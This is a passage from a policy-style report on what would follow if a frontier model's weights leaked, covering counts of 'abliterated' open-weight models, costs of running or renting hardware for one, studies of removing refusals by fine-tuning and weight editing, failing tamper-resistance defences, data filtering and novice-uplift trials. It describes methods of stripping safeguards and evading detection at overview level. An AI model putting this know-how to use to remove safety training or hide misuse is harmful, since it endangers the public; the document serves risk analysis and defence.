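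Investigators can also count uses of malware far more easily than uses of a model. SentinelOne recognised Babuk's descendants partly by a line of faulty English in the code, and Below0Day could test a computer for DoublePulsar over the internet. A model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no comparable trace on the victim's computer. The short record of LLaMA misuse, compared with the long record of ransomware attacks, therefore does not show that leaked models are harmless.

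The comparison is least reliable on hardware. Ransomware runs on almost any computer, and its operators pay nothing for the victim's machine. The language models that spread widely in 2023 and early 2024 could run on a laptop or on one or two gaming graphics cards. A leaked frontier model as large as GLM-5.1 would need about 16 such cards, even with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Thousands of people might download it, but only a few could run it at home. The rest would have to rent a machine or find someone willing to share one.

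## How copies circulate and what it costs to run them

No leaked frontier model is known to be in circulation, so researchers can't observe how one would spread. The closest comparison is open-weight models that third parties have altered to stop refusing requests. As with a leaked model, the original developer didn't release these versions and can't monitor who runs them.

The comparison with open models probably makes a leak look easier to exploit than it would be. People can usually share altered open models legally and find them with an ordinary search, and the original developers have often helped makers of free software add support for their models. A leaked closed model would have none of these advantages. But a stolen frontier model would be more capable and more famous than most open ones, so more people might volunteer to help get it running.

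### How many altered models there are

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results, and nobody checked its classifications by hand, so these totals are approximate.

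Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had earlier used a different method to identify 11,598 models likely to lack safeguards. They traced which models and training data each one came from, since a model derived from one without safeguards probably lacks them too. They tested 84 of these at random, and all lacked safeguards. However, the total includes models that never had any, such as the original Mistral 7B, so it overstates how many models people have altered.

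Journalists have published simpler counts, mostly of "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited directly to remove refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, used a wider set of labels, and CBS News counted search results for a single word.

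| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any; about three quarters are compressed copies | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Altered models and their compressed copies | 11,635 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models labelled abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |
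| CBS News | October 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |

These counts overlap and use different definitions, so they can't be compared to calculate a growth rate. Within a single study, where the trend is clearer, 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month before a free tool that automatically removes refusals came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

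Download counts are harder to interpret. The models that Lin and colleagues found had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the ten most popular accounted for 47 percent of these, and several of those ten were general-purpose models, such as Mistral 7B and GPT-Neo, which people download for many reasons. Only about 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Downloads are even more concentrated across Hugging Face as a whole, where 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 percent of the total, according to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025).

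The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the automated tool's creator told the Financial Times people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. The figures are his own, and they don't show how many people downloaded the models, because one user or an automated system can download the same file many times.

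Most of the altered models come from a few families. 10a Labs traced 57 percent to Western developers, mainly Meta, Google and Mistral, and 38 percent to Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba with its Qwen models. Forty-one percent have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes a slightly larger example, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen that a popular YouTuber adapted for his viewers' computers. Hobbyists evidently prefer models they can run, and a frontier model would be about a hundred times as large.

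### How copies outlast the page they came from

Most people who alter models don't also compress them to run on home computers. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that altered models and at least 1,011 that compressed and re-uploaded them, and only 24 percent of the first group were also in the second. The re-uploaders took whatever was public, and some accepted requests. Each altered model had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, so deleting the original upload doesn't remove the model.

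Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files, which were 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs reports that copies of those files persist elsewhere, but not how many. The busiest re-uploaders might refuse to handle a leaked frontier model, since they work in public and have accounts to lose. That would slow its spread only a little, because a single anonymous engineer could compress and share it instead.

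Altered models also survive because hardly anyone tries to remove them. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face deleted one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up, despite having a content policy on such models. A leaked closed model would attract lawyers, as NovelAI's did, and would probably not stay on a large public site for long. The copies that mattered would then be on smaller sites and private computers. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had already spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of tracking where open models go among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

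Some enthusiasts are preparing for large sites to delete models. A post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026) describes a members-only archive that distributes open-weight models by BitTorrent, the method that spread LLaMA. On 30 November 2026, the archive held 33 entries totaling about 936 gigabytes. Twenty-three were models with their refusals removed, and 30 belonged to the Qwen family. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left in the archive.

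Every source page for the archive's models was still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so the archive has not yet saved a model from disappearing. LLaMA's torrents are stronger evidence that copies outlast the sites that host them, because they kept circulating while Meta sent takedown requests. The archive's members organised it as a precaution, before anyone had deleted the originals, and storing it costs little because the whole collection fits on a one-terabyte drive. GLM-5.1 alone, at 16 bits, would take up more space than all 33 entries together.

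### Genuine copies and fakes

People who download an open model can check it against the developer's own files. The PyTorchKR post reports such a check of the archive, which compared each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with that of the original on Hugging Face. All 33 entries matched. A leaked closed model has no published original to compare with. Somebody could run it and judge by its answers, as people did with miqu, but they would have to open the files first.

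A famous leak is good bait for malware because a criminal needs only a download with a plausible name, not the model itself, and victims who were looking for stolen weights are unlikely to go to the police. Düzgün found five malicious repositories on Hugging Face, which show that attackers already use lawful models as bait.

People can spot the crudest fakes by their size, since a few gigabytes can't contain a 754-billion-parameter model. But a criminal could describe a small file as an installer, or pad it with random data. If one of 20 downloads of the right size is genuine, somebody trying them in random order would need 10 or 11 attempts on average, and each 377-gigabyte file would take more than eight hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. Members of an established group can avoid most of these attempts by asking someone they trust, so fakes slow down isolated beginners much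 more than well-connected criminals.

### What criminals are known to run

Criminals already sell chatbots that they advertise as free of restrictions, and some have turned out to be existing models under a new name. According to Lin and colleagues, WormGPT and EscapeGPT, two services sold on underground forums, reportedly ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone could download for free. Customers were paying for convenience, and perhaps for a claim about the model that they couldn't check.

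Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about models without safeguards. Experienced users were giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT. The listings are few, but they show that help is available to people who couldn't set up a model alone.

On the open web, the same researchers found 52 applications running on such models. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one service. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use altered models, and it classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. The 1,643 programs include 110 that connect to the messaging service Telegram, so their users only have to message a bot.

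That 25 percent is based on what the programs claim to do, so it doesn't measure how many crimes they helped with. The category also includes some content that only exploits the lack of safeguards, and a language model again did the sorting without anyone checking its work. Many of the programs may have almost no users. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each.

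The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the automated tool multiplied the supply of altered models. 10a Labs links the faster growth to the spread of Ollama, a free program that downloads and starts a model with one command. The timing fits what happened with LLaMA and LockBit, whose use grew quickly once somebody had made them easy to run, but it doesn't prove that Ollama was the cause.

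Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is running on, but many owners have opened their installations to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. *Silent Brothers*, from SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, reports that a 293-day study with the scanning company Censys found 175,108 reachable machines in 130 countries. Slightly over 30 percent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). About 23,000 machines produced most of the activity, and 36 percent of all the machines were seen only once.

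At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1 percent, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This may be an undercount, because SentinelLABS could see only the instructions that a machine returned when queried, and a careful criminal wouldn't leave a machine open to strangers. The greater danger may be to the machines' owners, since an attacker who finds an open machine can use it to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity.

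These machines would be of little use for running a leaked frontier model. The most common models on them had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of all the model versions that SentinelLABS recorded were compressed to 4-bit formats. The machines' owners had chosen models to suit ordinary hardware.

### What the hardware costs

GLM-5.1, with its 754 billion parameters, is a reasonable stand-in for a leaked frontier model, though closed models may be larger. Its weights take up 377 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 12 of them to hold the weights:

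377 ÷ 32 ≈ 11.8

Twelve cards would cost almost $30,000 at Epoch AI's price of just under $2,500 each, not including the computers to put them in. Each card can draw 575 watts, so all 12 could draw 6.9 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket supplies. The model also needs some memory for the conversation.

Somebody with less money could keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, or even on its drive, and accept slow answers. The computer has to read every active weight once for each token, so

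tokens per second ≤ reading speed ÷ size of the active weights

GLM-5.1 uses 40 billion parameters per token, or 20 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The reading speeds below are typical round figures, and real systems would be somewhat slower than these limits.

| Where the weights are | Reading speed | Tokens per second, at most | 1,000-token answer | Million-token task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
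| Fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 0.35 | 48 minutes | 33 days |
| Ordinary memory in a server | 200 GB/s | 10 | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| Twelve gaming cards | 1,800 GB/s | 90 | 11 seconds | 3 hours |

A patient person could therefore put a few questions to a leaked model on a fairly ordinary computer. They could not realistically use it as an agent, because an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on a task. The slow option also depends on the model using only some of its parameters for each token. If it used all 754 billion, reading them from the drive would take nearly a minute per token.

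Renting avoids the purchase. The cost is

cards × price per card per hour × hours

Rental prices vary between companies and change often, so this estimate assumes $3 an hour for a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of these cards would cost $24 an hour and have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and several users' conversations. RAND assigns its lowest class of attacker a budget of $1,000, which would pay for about 42 hours, and the next class $10,000, which would pay for about 17 days. At $5 an hour per card, those times would fall to 25 hours and about 10 days.

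That is enough for one planned task, but not for keeping a model available all the time. Running the server for a 30-day month would cost $17,280 at the assumed price, or $864 each for a group of 20. Sharing works well because a server can answer many people at once. If it produced 1,000 tokens a second across all users, the rent would be less than $7 per million tokens, and 100,000 tokens would cost 67 cents.

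### How long home computers take to catch up

A person with one gaming graphics card can't run a model of this size at a useful speed, but can soon get an equally good small model that runs on the card. Epoch AI estimates that the best models for a single top gaming card match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, slightly above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months before. But frontier models had also improved by then, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69 a week later.

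Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. Its data also end in August 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest open models, which need much better hardware, have been only four months behind closed models on average since January 2026.

Judging by tests, a leaked model would therefore stay ahead of what people can lawfully run at home for about a year. During that year, it would benefit people who can pay for large machines or find someone who will share one. An engineer could shorten the delay for everyone else by distilling the leaked model into a small one, which would be easier with the weights than through a service that is monitored for distillation.

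### Who could run a leaked frontier model

| | One person at home | A group renting a server | A customer of someone else's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Twelve gaming cards, or a slow computer and patience | A rented server with eight data-centre cards | A phone or laptop |
| Cost, on the assumptions above | Almost $30,000 for the cards; much less for slow use | $24 an hour, shared | Under $7 per million tokens, plus the operator's profit |
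| Skill | Must find a genuine copy and install it | One member must be able to install it | Must find the service |
| Who could notice | People sharing the same download | The rental company, its payment firm and other members | The operator, its payment firm and anyone who signs up |

Use at home is the hardest to detect. The download can leave a trace, because people who share a file by BitTorrent can normally see each other's network addresses, and a developer could collect these by joining in. But an address shows only that somebody on that connection fetched the file. Once the model is running, requests to it stay on the home network unless the owner opens the machine to the internet. SentinelLABS notes that even if investigators find an exposed machine on a home network, there may be no company with the power to switch it off.

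A company that rents out servers can switch one off, and it normally has the customer's payment details and network address. It usually doesn't look at what customers run, though. It could search for files with the same hash as a known leaked copy, but quantising the weights changes the hashes. A group of attackers also has more members who might talk or whom the police might already be watching.

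For someone with little skill, the most realistic option is a service that runs the model for them. Similar services already operate openly with lawful models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that one company sells access to GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, for uses such as security testing, and had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article appeared. Another company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for a smaller altered model, according to 10a Labs. A service running stolen weights would have to hide from the developer's lawyers, which would make it harder to find and probably more expensive.

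A service selling access to a stolen model would have to attract customers, and investigators could sign up too. The developer could then ask it questions that its own model answers in a recognisable way. Lin and colleagues, working as outsiders, identified the models behind 65 of the 188 uncensored services they examined, often by watching network traffic. Every request would also pass through the operator's machines, and police could seize any records the operator kept. Closing the service would cut off all its customers at once, but anyone else with a copy of the weights could open another.

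## Experiments on removing safeguards from model weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals at modest cost, so thousands of open-weight models altered this way are in circulation. Researchers first showed this in 2023, and as of 2026 no published defence reliably prevents it. Someone with a stolen closed model could do the same to a more capable system, whose developer may have put less of its protection into the weights.

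### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it much more briefly on how to behave, including which requests to refuse. This fine-tuning leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring hidden abilities back.

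A developer adjusts a model's weights to make refusals more likely, and someone else who has the weights can use the same method to make answers more likely. They don't have to teach the model chemistry or programming, which would be more expensive.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how often Meta's Llama-3 models answered dangerous requests and, separately, the models' knowledge of related subjects. They tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers so that refusals could not affect the result. Removing the safeguards made the models answer dangerous requests much more often but had little effect on their knowledge.

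The researchers estimated a model's effective dangerous ability as

share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions correct

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85 percent. Each model's score is this accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers. If that share rose from 5 to 95 percent for both, the small model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, so testing an intact model is a poor way to judge what a thief would have. The measure is rough because a model that does well on harmless questions may still give poor answers to dangerous ones.

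### From the first experiments to current models

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish cut the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to about 1 percent for less than $200. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did much the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, for a few dollars at most. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many models depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. They could suppress this pattern by editing the weights, without further training. The "abliterated" models on Hugging Face take their name from this kind of editing.

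Those experiments used models that are now weak, but later studies have found the same thing in newer ones. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before its release. For *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues altered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially defended against tampering. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

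| Study | Models | Willingness before | Willingness after | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama-3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | Most answered under 5% of dangerous requests | Up to 95% answered | Almost no knowledge; answer quality fell by 10 to 30 points with fine-tuning and hardly at all with direct editing |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Trained to refuse | Refusals near 0% | General ability maintained |
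| Hossain and colleagues | 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters | Varied widely | Highest score above 0.74 for every model | At most a tenth of the score on a general knowledge test |

The last entry in the table is a limit that Hossain and colleagues set. They tried many variations of each method and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit. Without it, the results could mislead, because a model that agrees to almost any request may still be of little use. One version of Qwen3-8B answered harmful requests readily, but its score on the knowledge test had fallen from 59 to 18 percent.

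Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A law firm that trains a model to draft contracts could therefore end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than a frontier system. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were about as easy to alter as the 8-billion versions, or easier. Dombrowski and colleagues altered the 405-billion-parameter Llama by fine-tuning. In July 2026, Vadym Hadetskyi, Dario Pasquini and Artem Sorokin reported experiments in directly editing Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A company also sells access to GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, which is further evidence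 that size alone does not prevent the removal of refusals.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on Hossain and colleagues' measure before it was altered. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on offensive hacking. The unaltered model helped develop exploits without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

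### How much skill removal takes

Estimates of the skill required differ partly because researchers have studied two tasks. The first is removing refusals, which lets a user access the model's existing capabilities. The second, making the model better at biology or hacking, is much harder. Wallace and colleagues attempted both tasks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, which are far beyond the resources of any less-skilled attacker.

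The additional training had mixed results. On one biology test that required long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts. Much of that gain came from ending the refusals. The model remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after OpenAI trained it specifically for that task. An amateur who only removes refusals therefore gets much of the benefit on some tasks, but not a model that is expert at everything.

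Removing safeguards from a small open model now takes little skill, because a free program does it automatically. Doing the same to a very large model still takes an engineer. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could not alter the 405-billion-parameter Llama on their server with eight data-centre cards. They had to write a separate fine-tuning program for a compressed version, and they couldn't apply direct editing to it.

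GLM-5.1's size gives an idea of the cost of fine-tuning a large model. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would fill 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would mean renting three eight-GPU servers. At $3 an hour per GPU, the servers would cost $72 an hour, or $1,728 a day. This is a minimum, since fine-tuning needs more memory than holding the weights. A day's rental would exceed the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to its lowest class of attacker, but the next class, with $10,000, could pay for several days. Attackers would probably have more trouble with a closed model's unfamiliar architecture than with the rental cost.

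Once somebody has published an altered copy of a model, others can use it without removing the safeguards themselves, and they need no more skill than users of the original. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. His company sells tests of AI systems, and "every" is hard to verify, but the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face make the claim plausible for popular models.

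Anyone who gets past refusals in conversation has to repeat the effort, or copy someone else's wording, each time they start again, whereas a change to the weights stays in the file and reaches everyone who downloads it. Conversation can also get past some refusals but not others. At one point in Mindgard's week-long exercise, Kimi 2.6 was willing to explain how to build a bomb but not to plan a bombing.

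A beginner would still have trouble judging the quality of an altered copy. The fine-tuned Llama models gave noticeably worse answers to harmless trivia questions, though their multiple-choice test scores had barely changed. Someone seeking help with a subject they don't understand might miss this damage. People who had tested popular copies would probably comment on them, but users of a stolen model in a small private group would have fewer people to ask.

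### Training meant to resist alteration

Developers have tried to make refusals survive further training. In one method, TAR, the developer repeatedly alters the model during training as an attacker might, checks whether it still refuses, and adjusts the original weights so that later attacks work less well. Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities, so that a model trained to help with weapons would also become worse at ordinary tasks.

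Hossain and colleagues tested a published Llama model defended with TAR. The defence lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version. Few developers would accept that loss in a product. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

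The researchers then applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood full-strength fine-tuning. Some did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), in which only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this weaker attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. But every version of the defences they tuned this way left scores of at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

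Such defences often look stronger in the papers that introduce them than in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers measured several hundred for the best defences. Inventors cannot test every attack, so an attacker may use one they did not try.

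Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past TAR and SEAM with cheaper methods that involve no further training, raising success rates from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. They also developed training to counter these methods, but it lowered the success rates by only 10 to 20 percent. If a model still has the dangerous knowledge, attackers have many ways to reach it, and a defence has to block all of them.

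### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents from the training data that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, many of them harmless. A more careful version had a second program check the flagged documents, and the filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

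The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions related to biological threats and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models largely resisted learning it. They withstood more than ten times as much further training as models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the filtered models the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

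Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, which costs roughly $100 at $3 an hour per card. The 300 million tokens it used were about 0.05 percent of the text used in the original training. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a cheap attack on a small model, but not what would happen if someone spent $10,000. A larger model would also cost more to retrain.

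Supplying the missing knowledge during use worked better than training it back in. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. The attacker also has to find the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find them easily, a person could too, so the model may not add much. It could still help someone who doesn't understand what they have found.

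The researchers also tried using invented biology documents to replace dangerous knowledge with false information. The documents brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores on questions the models were supposed to get wrong. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

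OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered the training data for harmful material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, whereas training on half of a subject's literature may be enough for a model to learn most of it.

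Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data gives more durable protection when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they try to shape a general tendency, such as refusing harmful requests. The researchers leave open whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing material about software flaws would also likely make a model a worse programming assistant.

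### Models that developers never meant to release

A company releasing an open-weight model has to assume that strangers will alter it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tested altered versions before release and concluded that they did not reach its "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI could therefore publish gpt-oss without relying on the model's refusals to keep it below High.

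Closed models don't have to meet this condition. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology and chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Both companies sold these systems with additional protections. Casper and colleagues note that closed developers often rely on filters and rule enforcement as well as training. A thief would get the abilities that had worried the company without the filters and bans that helped make the model acceptable to sell.

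Direct evidence about closed models without safeguards is scarce. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which did not refuse requests. Even after OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, but about the same on average in an outside organisation's tests. This shows that a closed model can be capable without refusing requests. But o3 was below the High level and is now far behind the frontier.

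A closed model's weights probably have some protection, because developers train closed models, like open ones, to refuse harmful requests and may also filter their training data. OpenAI reused filters from the closed model GPT-4o when it prepared gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering but none had given precise details, so outsiders can't tell how much dangerous knowledge a stolen model would lack. The developer of a closed model also has less reason to filter strictly, because it can let a trusted biologist use knowledge that it blocks for everyone else.

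Developers of open-weight models don't always prepare them as carefully as OpenAI prepared gpt-oss. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Even specially defended models lost their safeguards in Hossain and colleagues' tests, so a closed model's refusals probably wouldn't be much easier to remove than an open one's. In 2023, a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, which suggests that they wouldn't be much harder to remove either. Open and closed models differ more in what they can do once they stop refusing.

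That difference is largest for the newest systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems, before the same hacking abilities become available without safeguards. It reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. If such a model's weights leaked, defenders would have only as long as it took an engineer to get the model running and remove its refusals.

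## Studies of what low-skilled users gain from capable models

An amateur with a leaked model that no longer refuses requests still has to do something harmful with its answers. To measure how much models help beginners, several research teams have given some people a model and others only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, mid-2025 models made little difference. Beginners attempting simulated cyberattacks also gained little from 2025 chatbots, but by April 2026 AI agents could complete the same exercises with very little human help.

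### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers often express it as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

The result depends heavily on what people can use without the model. Someone deciding whether to download leaked weights already has search engines, video sites and open-weight models that others have modified to stop them refusing requests. The marginal risk of a leak is only the risk it adds beyond these. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of novices succeed at a harmful task with a search engine, 10 percent with the best open-weight model and 12 percent with a leaked frontier model. The leaked model's success rate is six times that of the search engine, but the leak raises novices' success rate by only a fifth, because they could already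 use the open-weight model.

The main trials compared people who had language models with people who had the internet but no language models. They measured uplift over search engines, so their results would overstate what a leak of the same models would add today.

Success rates are also only part of the risk. A simple way to write the whole is

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

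If a leak raised each of the four factors by 20%, expected harm would roughly double, since 1.2^4 ≈ 2.07. Trials mostly measure the chance of success and provide little evidence about how many more people would try.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a longer piece of work with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

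Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making novices anywhere from much less successful to more than twice as successful.

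So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Five successes and 71 failures give odds of 5 to 71, so doubled odds would mean a success rate of

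10 ÷ (10 + 71) ≈ 0.123

or about 12 percent. That would have been nine or ten successes among the people with models instead of four.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one of these, 69 percent of them succeeded, against 55 percent of those without models, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the fact because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. But it makes it unlikely that those models had a very large effect on those users.

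Participants often failed to get good help from the models. On one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked for this. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

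The models had no safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers, so in this respect they were more like a leaked copy than an ordinary subscription. The trial still gives little evidence of how much the best models of late 2026 would help a novice, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. Results on two tasks suggest that newer models could help more. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because it depends on practical skill, but more than half of the people without models managed it. On the other, the models' own mistakes held people back, and developers can reduce those mistakes.

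In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Better answers without better results

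Novices gained far more from models of about the same age when the tasks were done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

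That figure is probably a ratio of odds rather than of scores, because scores rose at most about fourfold on any single test. If so, a novice who would answer 20 percent of questions correctly alone would answer about 51 percent correctly with models. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

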